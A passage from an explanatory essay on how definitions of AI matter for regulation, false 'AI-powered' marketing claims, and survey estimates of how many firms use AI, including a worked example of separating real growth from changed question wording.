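Some laws do need to single out systems that learn. The British government's 2023 white paper on regulation defined AI by two features, adaptivity and autonomy, because each creates a specific difficulty. When a system has learned its own rules, its makers may be unable to explain its results, and when it acts without continuing human control, it may be unclear who is responsible. This kind of definition helps courts decide doubtful cases because a judge can ask whether either difficulty is present, and neither is much of a problem in a mechanical governor, for example.

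### False claims to use AI

A regulator that wants to punish a company for falsely advertising AI has to show that the product isn't AI, rather than that it is, so a broad definition helps the company.

A supplier might sell the kiosk's spreadsheet as "AI-powered forecasting". The claim is arguably true under the US Code, because the spreadsheet builds a model from data and makes a prediction, but it is probably false under the Commission's guidelines. A customer who expected something like ChatGPT would feel misled in either case. The customers in the AI-washing experiment did little to punish a company they knew had made a false claim, so leaving the matter to the market may not be enough.

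A more specific claim would be easier to act against. If the supplier says the forecast improves with each day's sales, an inspector can enter new sales and see whether the 10 and the 2 change. If a company says a program answers its customers' letters, an inspector can find out whether staff are writing the replies. Neither test requires a definition of AI. "Powered by AI" on the packaging is much harder to disprove, which may be one reason companies like it.

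### Counting the businesses that use AI

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI can depend heavily on how the people answering understand the term. In an invented example of 1,000 firms, 80 use chatbots or similar tools. Another 120 don't, but use other software that learned from data, for example to detect fraud. A further 300 use only regressions like the kiosk's. Without any firm lying or making a mistake, the share reporting that they use AI could be 8% if they take the term to mean chatbots, 20% if they include all software trained by machine learning in the usual sense, or 50% if they apply the US Code's definition generously.

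Gallup's survey of Americans shows that this is plausible. Nearly everyone had used something that Gallup counted as AI, but only about a third said they had used AI. A national survey of city governments might have a similar problem with number plate readers, which most of the researchers surveyed by Krafft and colleagues called AI but city staff in Seattle did not. The result would depend on whether the police department or a computer scientist at the local university filled in the form.

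Firms also buy software without knowing how it works. An accountant who uses a program to flag odd invoices may not know whether it applies hand-written rules or a trained model. The firm's marketing department might be more confident, since it has an incentive to say the firm uses AI.

Changing the question can make it hard to measure growth, which is the main use of such a survey. The office might ask "Do you use AI?" one year and get 8%, then add examples such as fraud detection and demand forecasting the next year and get 20%. A newspaper might report that the use of AI had more than doubled. To find out how much of the rise is real, the office can give half the firms the old wording in the second year. If 11% of that half say yes, about 3 points of the rise come from firms taking up AI and 9 from the new wording. The halves have to be large enough, though. With only 500 firms in each,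 chance alone could easily move the 11% by two or three points, about as much as the growth the office is trying to detect.

A statistical office can also leave the term out of the main questions and ask what the software does, such as whether a program writes or summarises text for staff, or whether one that learned from past sales forecasts orders. Respondents still need to know something about their software, but they don't have to decide what counts as AI. The list of uses will go out of date, since one written in 2019 would probably have left out chatbots. The office can add questions as new uses appear, keep the old ones unchanged, and publish the results for each question separately, so that readers can add up whichever uses they count as AI.
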